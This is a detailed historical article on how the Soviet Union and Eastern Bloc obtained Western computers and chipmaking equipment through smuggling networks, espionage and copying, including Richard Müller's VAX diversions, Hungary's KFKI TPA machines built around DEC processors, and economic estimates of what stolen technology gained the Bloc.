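The trade diversion programme supplied Western chipmaking machines, which had much of the manufacturing know-how built in that a copying team could not get from a photograph. According to the Pentagon paper, in one year in the early 1970s the Soviet Union illegally acquired 30 crystal pullers, which grow the cylinders of pure silicon that factories slice into wafers. It also acquired 99 diffusion furnaces, which heat wafers so that added chemicals soak in and change how the silicon conducts, and 10 mask aligners, which are used to print the circuit patterns. The next year it got another 24 crystal pullers and 64 furnaces.

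Over about a decade, the total came to more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment. This figure includes machines that the embargo did not cover, since the caption to the paper's chart describes the equipment as both controlled and uncontrolled. The paper does not give separate totals for the two. Readers have often taken the figure as the number smuggled, and the wording in parts of the paper can give that impression.

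These purchases included only three integrated-circuit testers in the first year and one in the second. This may be partly why the electronics ministry later wanted the Xincom machine so badly. The Pentagon thought a lack of automatic test equipment was still an acute weakness in Soviet factories in 1985.

The diverted goods also included materials and finished chips. Before 1980 the Soviet Union legally bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon, mainly from the United States, West Germany and Japan. When Western governments restricted the sales, it kept buying through intermediaries. Trading companies may have shipped as many as 100 million finished chips a year to the Eastern Bloc. These are Pentagon estimates, and the one for finished chips is explicitly an upper limit.

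An office in the trade ministry, staffed largely by intelligence officers, ran the programme and grew from about 12 people in 1970 to about 70 in 1983. It relied on private Western traders, whom the Pentagon called "diverters-for-hire", to do the buying. Some took an agreed fee and others a percentage of the price. A trader usually settled the contract in Moscow, where Western police could not watch, and then arranged the front companies, purchase, storage and shipping himself. The Soviet side paid him through a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay once he met the agreed conditions. If customs caught the shipment, the trader faced prosecution, while the Soviet officials who had ordered it risked little.

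American officials counted about 300 firms in more than 30 countries that took part in diversions, and thought there were more. They disagreed about how much manufacturers were to blame. The Office of the Secretary of Defense said that makers of production equipment were often victims and rarely took part knowingly. A year earlier, Casey had listed "unscrupulous Western manufacturers" among those responsible.

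### Richard Müller and the VAXes

The best-known of these traders was Richard Müller, a West German businessman whom American officials called Mueller. He began supplying the Eastern Bloc in the early 1970s and at one time had more than 75 firms in six Western countries. A US federal court indicted him in 1977 for illegal trading. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars.

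In 1981 he was put on a government list of forbidden high-technology customers. Time magazine reported that he nevertheless bought two new VAX-11/780s and other equipment between 1981 and 1983. On paper, the buyer was Deutsche Integrated Time, a firm he controlled, and the seller was DEC's West German subsidiary. To DEC's sales staff, this could look like one German company buying from another. The machines then went missing, and American officials could only assume they had gone East.

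A separate and larger consignment went from the United States to one of Müller's front companies in South Africa, then towards Sweden through West Germany. Time's *A computer bound for the Soviet Union is seized* reports that only a day before the Swedish container ship Elgaren was due to stop in Hamburg for seven hours, American officials told their West German colleagues that it was carrying contraband for the Soviet Union. After it docked, a judge refused a search warrant because he thought the evidence insufficient, but a three-member appeals court reversed his decision while the ship was still in port. In *Letter to Gerhard Stoltenberg from Donald T. Regan* (1983), the US Treasury Secretary thanked the West German finance minister for detaining the equipment on 9 November.

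Other parts of the consignment had already reached Sweden. Less than two weeks later, police and customs officers were watching four crates in the port of Helsingborg, according to The Press' *Computer probe* (1983). The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported that Swedish officials detained the computer there an hour before it was due to leave for the Soviet Union.

The central item in the cargo was a VAX, an ordinary commercial computer, though the Christian Science Monitor called the shipment a complete missile guiding system. Pentagon officials did have military uses in mind, such as simulating cruise missile flights. But the department's 1985 paper attributed Soviet interest in VAXes to their value in designing chips, which is a likelier reason for ordering several at once with so much related equipment.

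Accounts of the seizure's size differ. Casey spoke of "several" VAXes and 30 tons of related equipment. The Christian Science Monitor's *Technology transfer and our allies* put the total at nearly 50 tons, including one VAX-11/782. Air & Space Forces Magazine counted two 11/782s, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense counted seven large VAXes in the whole attempted shipment. The figures may differ partly because an 11/782 contains two 11/780 processors, and partly because some sources included goods that customs never found.

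American officials disagreed about how much of the equipment got through. Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official responsible for technology security, said that customs had recovered 7 of 15 containers and that the bulk of the equipment had got through. His own department wrote the following year that Sweden and West Germany had seized "much of it". Casey called the case a success, but added that Müller's firms and others like them had already diverted much larger quantities of computing and electronic equipment. Nobody published a list of what the eight missing containers held or where it ended up. Bryen was campaigning for stricter controls at the time, so his account should be read with some caution. Still, the two VAXes that Müller bought in West Germany had disappeared before anyone searched a ship, and there is no good reason to think they were the only ones.

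Hungarian records suggest that Müller also supplied the Soviet Union through Hungarian companies. *Fabulous Spy Games* (Borvendég, 2021), a study of Hungary's trade networks, claims that everything he obtained for the Soviet Union reached Moscow this way, but the Hamburg and Helsingborg seizures show that this is too sweeping. The book also cites a Hungarian security report of April 1984 that names the trading company Technoimpex as his client. The report says that the West German police arrested him, but he was still free that December, when Air & Space Forces Magazine placed him behind the Iron Curtain. The report is therefore reasonable evidence that he had Hungarian customers, but it isn't reliable about the details.

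Müller gave himself up in June 1989, and a court released him on high bail, according to Kahl's *Gesuchter Ost-Händler stellt sich* (1989). Tech Monitor reported that the Pentagon had meanwhile swapped the machines seized in West Germany with the US Air Force for an old IBM 4341, which it installed in a centre for tracking export licences. A notice there dedicated the centre to the KGB, "which funded this project".

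### Canada, Switzerland and Bulgaria

Other traders besides Müller handled DEC's computers. In April 1984 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing seven men and five companies of sending DEC systems to Canada and Switzerland between 1980 and 1982 and re-exporting them to the Soviet Union and East Germany (*7 Indicted by U.S. in an Export Case*, The New York Times, 1984). The shippers allegedly listed Canada as the destination on the shipping papers when they knew that the goods were going on to Europe. Canada was a useful first stop because American firms needed no elaborate cover for a shipment to a friendly neighbour.

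The attempts continued after the seizures of 1983. In December 1988 US customs officers in Miami arrested a man who had allegedly tried to ship a VAX 8800, a large and much newer model worth $1.1 million, to Bulgaria. *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reported that the investigation covered six American cities and eight foreign countries, including Libya, Iran and Iraq.

The following May a grand jury indicted five people. Patrick O'Brien, the head of the Miami customs office, told reporters that the Soviet Union had sought computers on the black market to strengthen its air defences after a West German pilot embarrassed it by landing in Red Square. *Rust case spurred smuggling try, agent says* (Stars and Stripes, 1989) reported this claim, which rests on O'Brien's word. A simpler explanation fits the choice of machine just as well. Eastern factories were by then producing their own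 copies of the first VAXes, and the 8800 was far more advanced than anything they made.

### The East German secret police

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, ran both a secret police at home and a foreign intelligence service, and both helped obtain technology. Two economists later analysed almost 200,000 of the reports that the foreign service's informants sent back from the West, according to Robotics & Automation News' *The effect of industrial espionage on economic growth*. Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020) found that relatively few high-quality items brought most of the economic benefit. The Soviet figures show a similar pattern, with a few hundred valuable acquisitions among hundreds of thousands of documents.

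The Stasi's Main Department XVIII watched over the East German economy. Its priorities included foreign trade, science and technology, and the defence industry, according to Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online collection. The growth of microelectronics changed the department's organisation considerably. In 1983 the Stasi moved supervision of KoKo, the state's secretive hard-currency trading arm, into a separate unit.

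The people who bought Western goods for East German industry therefore routinely dealt with the Stasi. The memoir *Deckname Saale* describes how its author became friends with his Stasi officer, whose family he knew. The author's children met the officer several times and believed that he worked for the ministry responsible for electrical engineering, and so was a sort of colleague of their father's.

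In *Kadersicherung*, a study of the Stasi's work in high-technology industry, Buthmann argues that the Stasi did not run the East German computer industry. It pushed into industry to pursue its own aims, whatever harm it caused there, but did not replace the managers. Secrecy and security checks could therefore hamper the same engineers who benefited from stolen samples.

After reunification, German courts had to decide whether to punish East Germans who had broken the embargo. In July 1997, Germany's highest criminal court held that prosecuting them could be disproportionate if it served none of the recognised purposes of punishment (BGH 1997). The embargo and the state that had evaded it no longer existed, so a conviction seemed unlikely to deter anyone.

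### Hackers who sold passwords

The KGB also bought access to Western computers without moving any goods. In February 1990 a West German court convicted Dirk Brzezinski, Peter Carl and Markus Hess of selling computer access to a KGB agent in East Berlin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hackers Guilty of Selling Codes*. They had obtained passwords and codes for important military and research computers in the United States, Western Europe and Japan. All three confessed and received suspended sentences of 14 months to two years. A fourth man, Karl Koch, had killed himself before the trial.

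The hackers' sentences were light compared with those that smugglers could face in America, though the potential losses from hacking were of a different kind. Hacking could supplement smuggling but not replace it, because a password gives access to what is stored on a machine only until someone changes it, and does not provide a factory with a computer it can use every day.

### Expulsions, extradition and faulty chips

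Western governments learned most about the Soviet effort from Vetrov, who had served in Paris for the KGB and then worked at Directorate T in Moscow, where he evaluated the material its officers sent home. In 1981 he began passing documents to the French, who named his file Farewell, and President Mitterrand told President Reagan about it that summer. Vetrov identified 250 of the KGB's technology officers in the West by Oleson's count, or more than 200 according to The Moscow Times' *CIA sabotage helped crush Soviet economy*. In 1983, 25 countries expelled 141 Soviet citizens, and France's expulsions removed one of the KGB's largest groups of technology officers.

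Expulsion did not work against private traders. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 1984 that Müller and another West German, Werner Bruchhausen, remained free because countries did not extradite people for illegal trading. British police arrested Bruchhausen the following May, and Britain extradited him. The Los Angeles Times article *West German 'Techno Bandit' Did 'Tremendous Harm,' Prosecutor Says* reports that he stood trial in Los Angeles for fraud, a charge that probably let prosecutors get round the limit on extradition. The judge sentenced him to 15 years for diverting more than $6 million of equipment, according to the newspaper's *Techno-Bandit Gets 15 Years for Illegal Exports to Soviet Bloc*.

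The CIA also tried to sabotage the technology that the KGB was stealing. Gus Weiss, an economist on the staff of the US National Security Council and the author of *Duping the Soviets*, proposed the idea to Casey in January 1982. Vetrov had supplied the KGB's shopping list, so the CIA could work with American manufacturers to alter the products on it and let the KGB obtain them. One plan was to supply chips that would pass the buyer's tests but fail later in use. According to an account that Oleson cites, the president of Texas Instruments let the CIA prepare a chip tester for Soviet agents to intercept in Rotterdam. The tester worked at first but went wrong after a few months.

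Weiss expected the plan to help even if the KGB discovered it, because Soviet engineers would then have to test every Western part repeatedly. The problem could be worse for a team copying a chip layer by layer, because it would reproduce any fault built into the circuit and might take months to find out whether the fault was DEC's or its own.

It is hard to establish how much damage the altered products did. Most of the public evidence comes from Weiss and from Thomas Reed, who served with him on the National Security Council and later described the operation in a book, according to The Vindicator's *REAGAN ERA Book reveals sabotage by CIA*. The most famous story, about faulty software that wrecked a Soviet gas pipeline, is also the most doubtful. The journalist Alex French investigated it for Wired, and a summary of his article (2020) describes the episode as murky on close examination.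 Accounts also differ on when the operation began. Oleson puts it in early 1982, while Chronik der Mauer, a German history of the Berlin Wall, puts it in December 1983. It seems well supported that the CIA passed on faked blueprints and chip designs, but not that these crippled Soviet industry.

At a meeting of senior KGB staff in December 1983, weeks after the seizures in Hamburg and Helsingborg, the head of foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, called for new resources to buy high technology because CoCom had tightened its controls.

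DEC's chip designers knew that Eastern engineers were photographing their work. On the CVAX, a later VAX processor chip, they put a message in Russian, too small to read without a microscope. The files of the Stasi's Erfurt office include a picture of the message and a translation that begins, "When will you finally stop stealing". East German engineers had copied the MicroVAX chip in the same city.

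## Which DEC machines were sold under an Eastern name?

KFKI, the Budapest institute that had copied the VAX-11/780, obtained DEC's own MicroVAX processors instead of copying them. It sold computers containing them as TPAs, a name it had used since 1968. Most TPAs were KFKI's own designs, and even the MicroVAX models seem to have contained a good deal of Hungarian hardware. Short histories of Eastern Bloc computing often say that 32-bit DEC computers reached Hungary and were simply relabeled as TPAs, which is right about the processors but leaves out the Hungarian work.

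### Why KFKI called a computer an analyser

The TPA name began as a disguise meant for Hungarian planners, not Western customs. The authorities had stopped several independent projects because the Central Committee had ruled in favour of Soviet computers, but KFKI carried on with its "stored program analyser". *A TPA-évtizedek* compares this with DEC's choice of the name "programmed data processor", which it says DEC adopted because Congress had barred public institutions from buying more computers until they had used up their existing capacity. Lukács adds that the A in TPA later stood for the Hungarian word for "data processor", which brought the name very close to DEC's.

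"Analyser" was also a natural word for KFKI to choose. The institute had been making multichannel analysers since the 1950s. These instruments sort the pulses from a radiation detector by size and count the pulses in each channel, which gives physicists an energy spectrum. According to *Education by Minicomputer*, a KFKI report by Csákány, Holtzer and colleagues (1977), the analysers grew from 128 channels to 1,024, and by the mid-1960s physicists had more data than they could process. The logic of the older instruments was fixed in their wiring. An analyser that followed a stored program would be a computer, and could process the data as well as collect it.

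KFKI soon dropped the pretence. The same 1977 report, written in English, describes the TPA as the first Hungarian minicomputer and says it ran PDP-8 programs unmodified. The name probably mattered most around 1968, when, according to Szabo, the makers of another Hungarian computer, the EMG 830, called it a "process controlling module system". Officials then doubted that computers were worth their cost outside the military. The timing also helped. KFKI prepared the TPA for production just before the Bloc decided on its joint Ryad mainframes, according to PTI's *Jaszczurki za zelazna kurtyna* (2025), a Polish history of DEC-compatible machines.

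### A new label or a new computer?

Varga writes in *A TPA-évtizedek* that, from the mid-1980s, TPA stickers were put on several Western computers that had entered Hungary despite CoCom. He equates the TPA-11/510 with DEC's MicroVAX II, the 11/520 with the VAXstation II (a MicroVAX II with a graphics screen for a single user), and the 11/532 with the MicroVAX 3500.

Read literally, this means that KFKI relabelled whole DEC computers. But a few paragraphs later Varga counts 115 TPAs as systems built around an original processor. In a mailing-list message of June 2002, Varga wrote that these systems had DEC's processor, Hungarian memory cards, Hungarian printer and serial ports, and disk and tape controllers from Emulex, an American firm that made DEC-compatible equipment. Lukács's table is consistent with this, classing the TPA-11/510, 11/520, 11/530 and 11/535 as "processor + own". It lists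 their development years as 1987 to 1989.

Lukács's version is probably right for most of the machines, because a relabelled computer would have needed hardly any development. He was a deputy director of the institute that built them and should have known, though he also had some reason to stress the institute's own work. Varga may have used the equals sign loosely, to mean that a TPA model had the same processor and ran the same software as a DEC one. But Varga also mentions stickers on Western computers, and nobody has published an inventory showing how many complete machines came in.

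DEC's design made the hybrid fairly easy to build. One circuit board in the MicroVAX 3500 held the processor chip, the floating-point chip, the memory management and the connection to the rest of the computer, according to *KA650-A/B "MicroVAX III" CPU*, a technical description of that board. Anyone with the board still needed memory, ports and controllers, but KFKI had been making or buying all of these for its earlier TPAs. DEC itself sold functionally the same board under different names, and the version for its workstations differed only in the software licence that came with it.

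Some of KFKI's larger machines also mixed DEC and Hungarian parts. Varga looked inside a big VAX that reached Hungary around 1987, and concluded in an April 2000 message that its main processors were two VAX-11/780s that KFKI had upgraded to 11/785s. Some of its modules came from DEC and others were Hungarian, and DEC made the shared-memory box that joined the processors. Lukács lists KFKI's 11/785-class machines as copies, so his "copied" category may include some genuine DEC hardware.

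Western firms commonly sold other firms' computers under new names. In 1988 KFKI replaced its East German mainframe with an IBM-compatible one made by Hitachi in Japan and sold by the West German company BASF. One of the institute's veterans marked that machine "embargo!" on a slide in NJSzT iTF's *Adatközpontok* (2014), a collection of talks from the Hungarian computer society. The TPA-11/510 differed in how its processor had entered the country.

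### How many were there?

Varga and Lukács both give 115 as the number of 32-bit TPAs with original processors, but their totals differ, and Lukács's own figures are inconsistent. The table groups their figures under the same headings and counts KFKI's 25 TPA-11/540s, which were smaller VAX clones, as copies because Lukács's summary describes them as partly copied.

| | Varga | Lukács, sum of model tables | Lukács, summary |
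|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly or partly KFKI's design | 1,215 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Copies of DEC machines | 105 | 108 | 168 |
| Built around a bought processor | 115 | 215 | 215 |
| Total | 1,435 | 1,623 | 1,683 |

Lukács's two totals differ because his summary has an extra line for 60 copied 32-bit machines, which match no model in his tables. The tables do list 60 copied 16-bit machines, the TPA-1140s, so he most likely entered the same 60 twice. The lower total, 1,623, is the better one.

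Varga's total is 188 lower still, and 100 of those 188 are probably small 16-bit computers, the TPA-11/110 and 11/170, which Lukács also classes as "processor + own". Varga himself says that the 11/170 used the J11, a DEC microprocessor compatible with the PDP-11, but he seems to leave these machines out of his 115. Most of the remaining difference is in KFKI's own designs. Another veteran, Lajos Ivanyos, repeats Varga's figures of 1,435 and 1,215 in NJSzT iTF's collection. This is weak confirmation, because Ivanyos lists Lukács's history in his bibliography and Varga thanks Lukács for his help, so all of the figures may come from the same records.

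Whichever total is right, 32-bit machines with DEC processors made up 7 or 8 per cent of all TPAs. Lukács's tables list 163 TPAs that were 32-bit machines, and 115 of them had DEC processors. A Hungarian organisation that bought a VAX-compatible computer from KFKI was therefore more likely to get a DEC processor than a copy.

### Why buying replaced copying

To copy the MicroVAX chip, KFKI would have needed a chip factory close to DEC's standard, which copying the 11/780 had not required. Erfurt's attempt to copy the chip had led to only about ten computers by mid-1990.

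Buying processors was also more economical than copying them. A factory has to spread the cost of a copied design over a large output, and KFKI sold only about 115 of these machines. DEC made processors in far greater numbers. Systems with the CVAX, the successor to the MicroVAX chip, brought in $2 billion in their first twelve months, according to Bitsavers' *CVAX (1987)*, a history by Bob Supnik, who wrote most of the chip's microcode. A few hundred processors would hardly show in sales of that size. A processor board also fits in a suitcase, while Richard Müller's VAXes had travelled in shipping containers.

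Buying processors also saved years. KFKI's copy of the 11/780 came ten years after the original, but the institute was working on its own version of the MicroVAX II within about two years of that machine's release. Computers with the CVAX went on sale at the end of 1987, and by Lukács's dates KFKI finished its last model of this kind in 1989. A genuine processor also ran DEC's software without the work on microcode and timing that the TPA-11/580 had required.

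KFKI had already done this with its 16-bit machines, the TPA-11/110 and 11/170, which Lukács says were developed in 1984–87. Mihály Sándory, the institute's former director, thought that copying DEC's hardware had been difficult, and unnecessary from the start because users valued compatibility. Lukács attributes the change to the world market, where prices were falling quickly and processors had become a product of the semiconductor industry. KFKI moved into software and complete systems. Its programming staff grew from 37 to 130 by 1990 and brought in most of its income.

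### Who supplied the processors?

Nobody who worked on the machines seems to have said publicly where the processors came from. The most direct statement is in a 2002 message from Varga, a historian of the machines who was writing largely from what former staff and users had told him. He wrote that, as far as he knew, "they just bought (and smuggled) them in high quantities", but he named no supplier. Lukács's slides list "exploiting the embargo" among the features of the TPA business but do not explain how the business obtained embargoed parts.

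There is no evidence connecting Müller with KFKI, though his Hungarian customers make him an obvious suspect. The seizures that made him famous also came two years before the MicroVAX II existed. Some processors could have arrived under licence, and the last few might have come openly from DEC, which was in talks with KFKI in 1988 and later formed a joint company with it. But Varga describes the processors as "smuggled", which counts against legal supply as a general explanation.

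In September 1990, staff of KFKI's particle physics institute visited CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, to arrange Hungary's first internet connection. They came home with several tasks, including one to "legalise" the hardware and software of the institute's TPA computers. Piroska Giese, who took part, shows the budget in NJSzT iTF's collection. The budget has a price for the leased line, the router and the network software, and a question mark for the legalisation. The institute's mail computer was called RMK530, which suggests that it was a TPA-11/530, one of the models with a DEC processor. The budget entry shows that the machines lacked proper papers, but not whether the problem was the hardware or the software. It could have been only that the institute was using unlicensed copies of DEC's operating system.

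### The message on the CVAX

DEC's Russian message to Eastern copyists is in the CVAX's scribe lane, the narrow strip between neighbouring chips where a saw cuts the silicon wafer apart. Microscopists found it and published a photograph in Florida State University's *Steal The Best*. Supnik gives the English as "VAX: When you care enough to steal the very best". The inscription's existence is therefore beyond doubt, but its origin is harder to establish.

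In Supnik's account, an intelligence agency he does not name gave him the wording in 1983 and said it came from a stolen VAX-11/780 that was running a complex of Soviet SS-20 missiles. His folder on the affair is now in the Computer History Museum. According to the catalogue entry, *VAX Russian clone documents*, the printed Russian slogan that the agents handed over means only "When You Care, Get the Best", and the agents' English translation added the word "steal".

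That translation is also a pun on "When you care enough to send the very best", the slogan of the American greeting-card company Hallmark. A Soviet missile crew is unlikely to have known the slogan, so the agents probably made the joke themselves. DEC's version then seems to have been translated back into Russian from the English, since it includes the Russian verb for "steal". *Soviet PDP-11 Clones*, which transcribes the Russian text, calls it "horribly mangled". The text misspells the verb for "care" and otherwise follows the English almost word by word.

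The only source for the claim about the missiles is what the agents told DEC. Putting such messages on chips was not a general practice at the company, although Tech Monitor implied it was by writing that DEC used to inscribe its VAX chips this way. Supnik says the earlier MicroVAX chip had only its designers' initials. The CVAX had several jokes on it, including a poker hand with an ace up the player's sleeve, and he describes the Russian line as a way to let the Russians know "that we were thinking of them".

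The Stasi's picture and translation of the message show that it reached East Germany. Varga guessed that it never reached its intended readers, since the Hungarians bought the chip and had no reason to put it under a microscope. The MicroVAX 3500 used the CVAX, so Hungarian customers who bought a TPA-11/532 also had the message inside their computers, or at least the part that remained after sawing.

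### Did other countries do the same?

There is no good evidence that other Eastern Bloc manufacturers sold genuine DEC computers under their own names. Varga, who knows the Hungarian machines best, says he knows little about the rest of the Bloc. He also wrote that "they" never cloned even the MicroVAX II's processor, which may be true of Hungary, but Erfurt did clone it.

The other known DEC-compatible machines were local products. East Germany's K 1840 and the Soviet SM 1700 were copies of VAXes. PTI reports that by the end of the 1980s Romania had built about 4,500 machines in its Independent and Coral series, which were compatible with DEC's 16-bit PDP-11/34. These machines could still contain imported chips, and the figures don't show how many did.

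KFKI also had a reason to put its own label on smuggled computers, which most recipients did not. A Soviet design bureau that obtained a VAX through a front company kept it for its own use, but KFKI sold computers under a known brand, TPA, and had a service department and customers who expected that brand. In 1985 alone, 156 companies, 14 institutes of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences and seven foreign firms ordered TPA systems.

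Some of the machines with DEC processors also went abroad. Ivanyos lists a TPA-11/510 running VMS at Ludwigsfelde, in East Germany, where it controlled a precision measuring system from the West German firm Leitz. This Hungarian computer used DEC's own MicroVAX chip, while Robotron was developing the K 1820 in the same years around a copy of the chip made in Erfurt.

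## How much did copying and smuggling gain the Eastern Bloc?

A TPA with a DEC processor was nearly as modern as the computers that Western customers were buying, but KFKI sold few of them. The gain to the whole Bloc from copying and smuggling is harder to judge, because it depends on what computers the Bloc would otherwise have had. Soviet officials recorded large savings, while American analysts kept finding the Soviet Union years behind. Both can be right, because copying and smuggling could save Soviet industry years of work and still leave it behind a faster Western industry.

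### What the Soviet ministries claimed to save

Soviet defence industries reported that Western hardware and documents saved them 1.4 billion rubles in research costs from 1976 to 1980. The Office of the Secretary of Defense, which published the figure, found that the yearly savings doubled over the period. Two ministries, one for aviation and one for armour and electro-optics, accounted for almost half a billion rubles, which American analysts estimated was equivalent to more than 100,000 person-years of research.

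In 1980 the ministries saved about 400 million rubles, while the VPK's purchasing budget was about half a billion. Collectors probably spent much less than the full budget, since they met only a third of the requests. The savings figure also covers only part of what they brought in and leaves out capital costs. Even so, the figures don't show that the VPK made much of a profit.

It may not have cared, because its customers wanted better weapons. Soviet officials credited documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter with saving five years of development, and research that would have cost $55 million in the United States. Engineers used the documents to design radars that let a fighter find and attack aircraft flying below it, where echoes from the ground would otherwise hide the target. They adopted American signal-processing methods, including fast Fourier transforms, which separate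 an echo into its frequencies and so help to detect moving targets.

In the early 1980s more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year, nearly all of them, used Western material. The material led designers to change their approach in about a hundred projects and prompted several hundred new ones on subjects nobody had been working on. In more than a thousand, it shortened or removed a stage of the research, saving up to two years in advanced projects and up to five in early ones. In several thousand, it raised the "technical level" of the work, which could mean a great deal or very little, so the total of 5,000 is a poor guide to the gain. The Pentagon also concluded that the basic time needed to field a new weapon had stayed about the same. The Soviet military seems to have gained more sophisticated weapons and freed engineers for other projects, rather than getting weapons sooner.

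The CIA's undated paper *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Projected Soviet Technological Needs* estimated that illegally acquired chipmaking equipment and know-how could meet all of the Soviet military's needs for microelectronics, or half of the whole country's. The estimate was of capacity, and Soviet factories often produced much less than their equipment allowed.

### Thousands of machines that ran Western software

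Outside the military, the main gain was software. The Soviet SM-3 and SM-4 minicomputers ran unmodified programs for DEC's PDP-11, according to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), and factories in six East European countries and Cuba also made PDP-11 copies. On the Ryad mainframes, the Bloc's programmers seemed to use most of the system software that IBM released before 1978, some of it under new names.

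Software was also much easier to copy than hardware. The CIA estimated that a team needed one to four years to reverse engineer a microprocessor, but that even a novice could start copying a program immediately.

Not every program was useful, though. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) found that many IBM programs were written for institutions quite unlike Soviet ones, and that others needed more memory or disk space than a Ryad had. Soviet users mostly ran programs they had rewritten from ones for the Minsk-32, an older domestic computer. Programs for scientific calculation were presumably more useful to them than programs for running an American company.

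### How far behind the Bloc remained

The 1985 assessment was subtitled "Little Prospect for Catching Up". For most kinds of equipment, it compared when American and Soviet customers first received civilian products that did the same job.

| Technology | American lead in years, late 1984 |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3 to 5 |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4 to 6 |
| Mainframes | 7 to 8 |
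| Large software systems | 5 to 10 |
| High-performance disks | about 10 |
| Magnetic tape drives | 18 |

The gap was smallest for memory chips and widest for disks and tapes, which depend on very precise mechanical parts. Western engineers thought that the slow Soviet and Bulgarian disks would severely limit any computer faster than about five million operations per second.

The gap in 16-bit minicomputers seems to have been closing. The SM-4 came five years after the PDP-11 model it first resembled, and the SM-5 probably came only three years after its DEC counterpart. By then, however, DEC had moved its larger machines to 32 bits. The CIA expected a Soviet 32-bit minicomputer by the end of 1985, but the 32-bit SM 1700 did not go into production until 1987.

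For mainframes, the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) put the lag at about seven years in the mid-1970s and predicted that it would grow. The CIA expected the Bloc to be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s by the late 1980s. First deliveries don't show the lag growing, since both Ryad families arrived seven to eight years after the IBM machines they were modelled on. But the forecast was about computers in use, and an ordinary customer in the late 1980s may well have had a Ryad of the second family. The CIA added about four years to the mainframe gap after accounting for quantity, quality and value for money.

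The Soviet Union produced far fewer minicomputers and microprocessors than the West. Soviet officials hoped to make 1,000 SM minicomputers a year by 1982, while DEC had almost 100,000 PDP-11s installed around the world by the end of 1981. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. From fragmentary information, the analysts suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000.

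These gaps did not lead directly to weaker weapons. The Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important projects, and its engineers could sometimes design around poor ones. Soviet long-range missiles, for example, carried three computers, while American ones carried one. Some of the Soviet computers failed in test flights, but the CIA knew of no test that had failed as a result. The CIA did think that the lack of very fast computers had delayed, weakened or ended some projects, and that missile defence was among the areas worst affected. The United States had delivered its first commercial supercomputer in 1976, and the Soviet Union still had none.

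### About a tenth of the Ryads expected

Ryad fell further short in production than in technology. The CIA estimated that the Bloc's factories made 1,701 Ryads from 1971 to 1975, or 10 to 15 per cent of the number expected. The Soviet government never published a target. Analysts inferred one from a deputy head of the state planning agency, who hinted in 1971 that 12,000 to 15,000 would be available. The hint may have been a boast. Output was growing quickly, though, from 40 machines in 1972 to 886 in 1975.

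Even so, the programme had clearly gone wrong. The two largest models were still in development in 1975. Poland, which was meant to be a major producer, had built one prototype. The Ryads that customers received had only about a quarter of the planned memory, and the Soviet ES-1030 ran at 60 to 70 per cent of its planned speed.

Factories had few suitable integrated circuits until 1974, and the military got first choice of the better ones. Workers wired the machines and inserted components by hand. They tested subassemblies with voltmeters and oscilloscopes, whereas most Western manufacturers used computers. A Soviet computer ran for 11 to 12 hours a day, while Western firms thought 16 to 18 hours were necessary to justify the cost. It also needed two and a half to three times as many staff as a Western one.

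Copying also took a lot of labour. East Germany dismantled and measured an IBM computer to build its ES-1040, and the CIA estimated that East German scientists and engineers then spent at least 7,000 person-years developing prototypes ready for production. The ES-1040 was one of the best machines in the Ryad family, but the labour it required makes copying look much less like a short cut.

### What spying did for East German productivity

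The Stasi reports that Glitz and Meyersson analysed allow a more direct test of what stolen technology was worth. Stasi staff had given each report keywords, and the economists matched the 2,000 most common ones to 16 branches of industry where they could. This let them assign 151,627 items to at least one branch. About two-thirds of these concerned computers, electronics and office machines.

They then estimated productivity in each branch in East and West Germany. The measure, total factor productivity, is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Its growth is roughly:

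growth in productivity = growth in output per worker − 0.33 × growth in capital per worker

For each branch, the economists counted the items that arrived over three years, relative to the branch's output. They compared this with the change in the productivity gap between West and East over the next three years. They adjusted for the initial size of the gap, the number of patent applications on each side, lasting differences between branches, and events that affected all branches in a given year.

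Branches that received more information caught up faster, or fell behind more slowly. In the published article, Glitz and Meyersson estimated that without espionage East German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower relative to West Germany's at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's summary of the article, *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), gives the gain as about 15 per cent, which is the same estimate measured from the lower level without espionage. The 2017 working paper implied a loss of only about 6 per cent, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

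The Stasi may have sent its informants to industries that were about to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson ran two further tests. One used only the variation in information that came from where informants already were in 1970. The other used the drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting, often for reasons unrelated to the Stasi's plans. Both tests gave larger effects than the main method. The information also did not predict how West Germany's productivity changed relative to that of other Western countries, as it might have if it had only tracked West German innovation. The sample has only 16 branches, but the result is better evidence than the savings the VPK recorded, because it compares industries that received a lot of stolen information with ones that received less.

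East Germany's computer and electronics sector fell further behind West Germany's, even though it received the most intelligence from espionage. West German productivity in the sector was about 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. The 2017 simulation suggests that the ratio would have reached 6.6 without espionage.

Part of the reason may be that stolen information helped most where East German industry was already close to West Germany's level. In the quarter of cases with the widest gaps, the economists found no statistically reliable effect. Engineers presumably needed good parts and modern machines to make much use of a stolen document.

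Espionage also seems to have displaced research at home. Branches that received more information applied for fewer patents over the next three years. Kristie Macrakis, a historian of the Stasi, argued that its technical spying ultimately failed because its secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs and because it drew resources away from East Germany's own innovation. The patent figures support her second point, but in the 2017 simulation the lost patents cancelled only about a quarter of the productivity gain. That estimate may be too low, since the loss of a research tradition could take longer than three years to show, or too high, since an engineer who adapts a stolen design is still doing research but has nothing new to patent.

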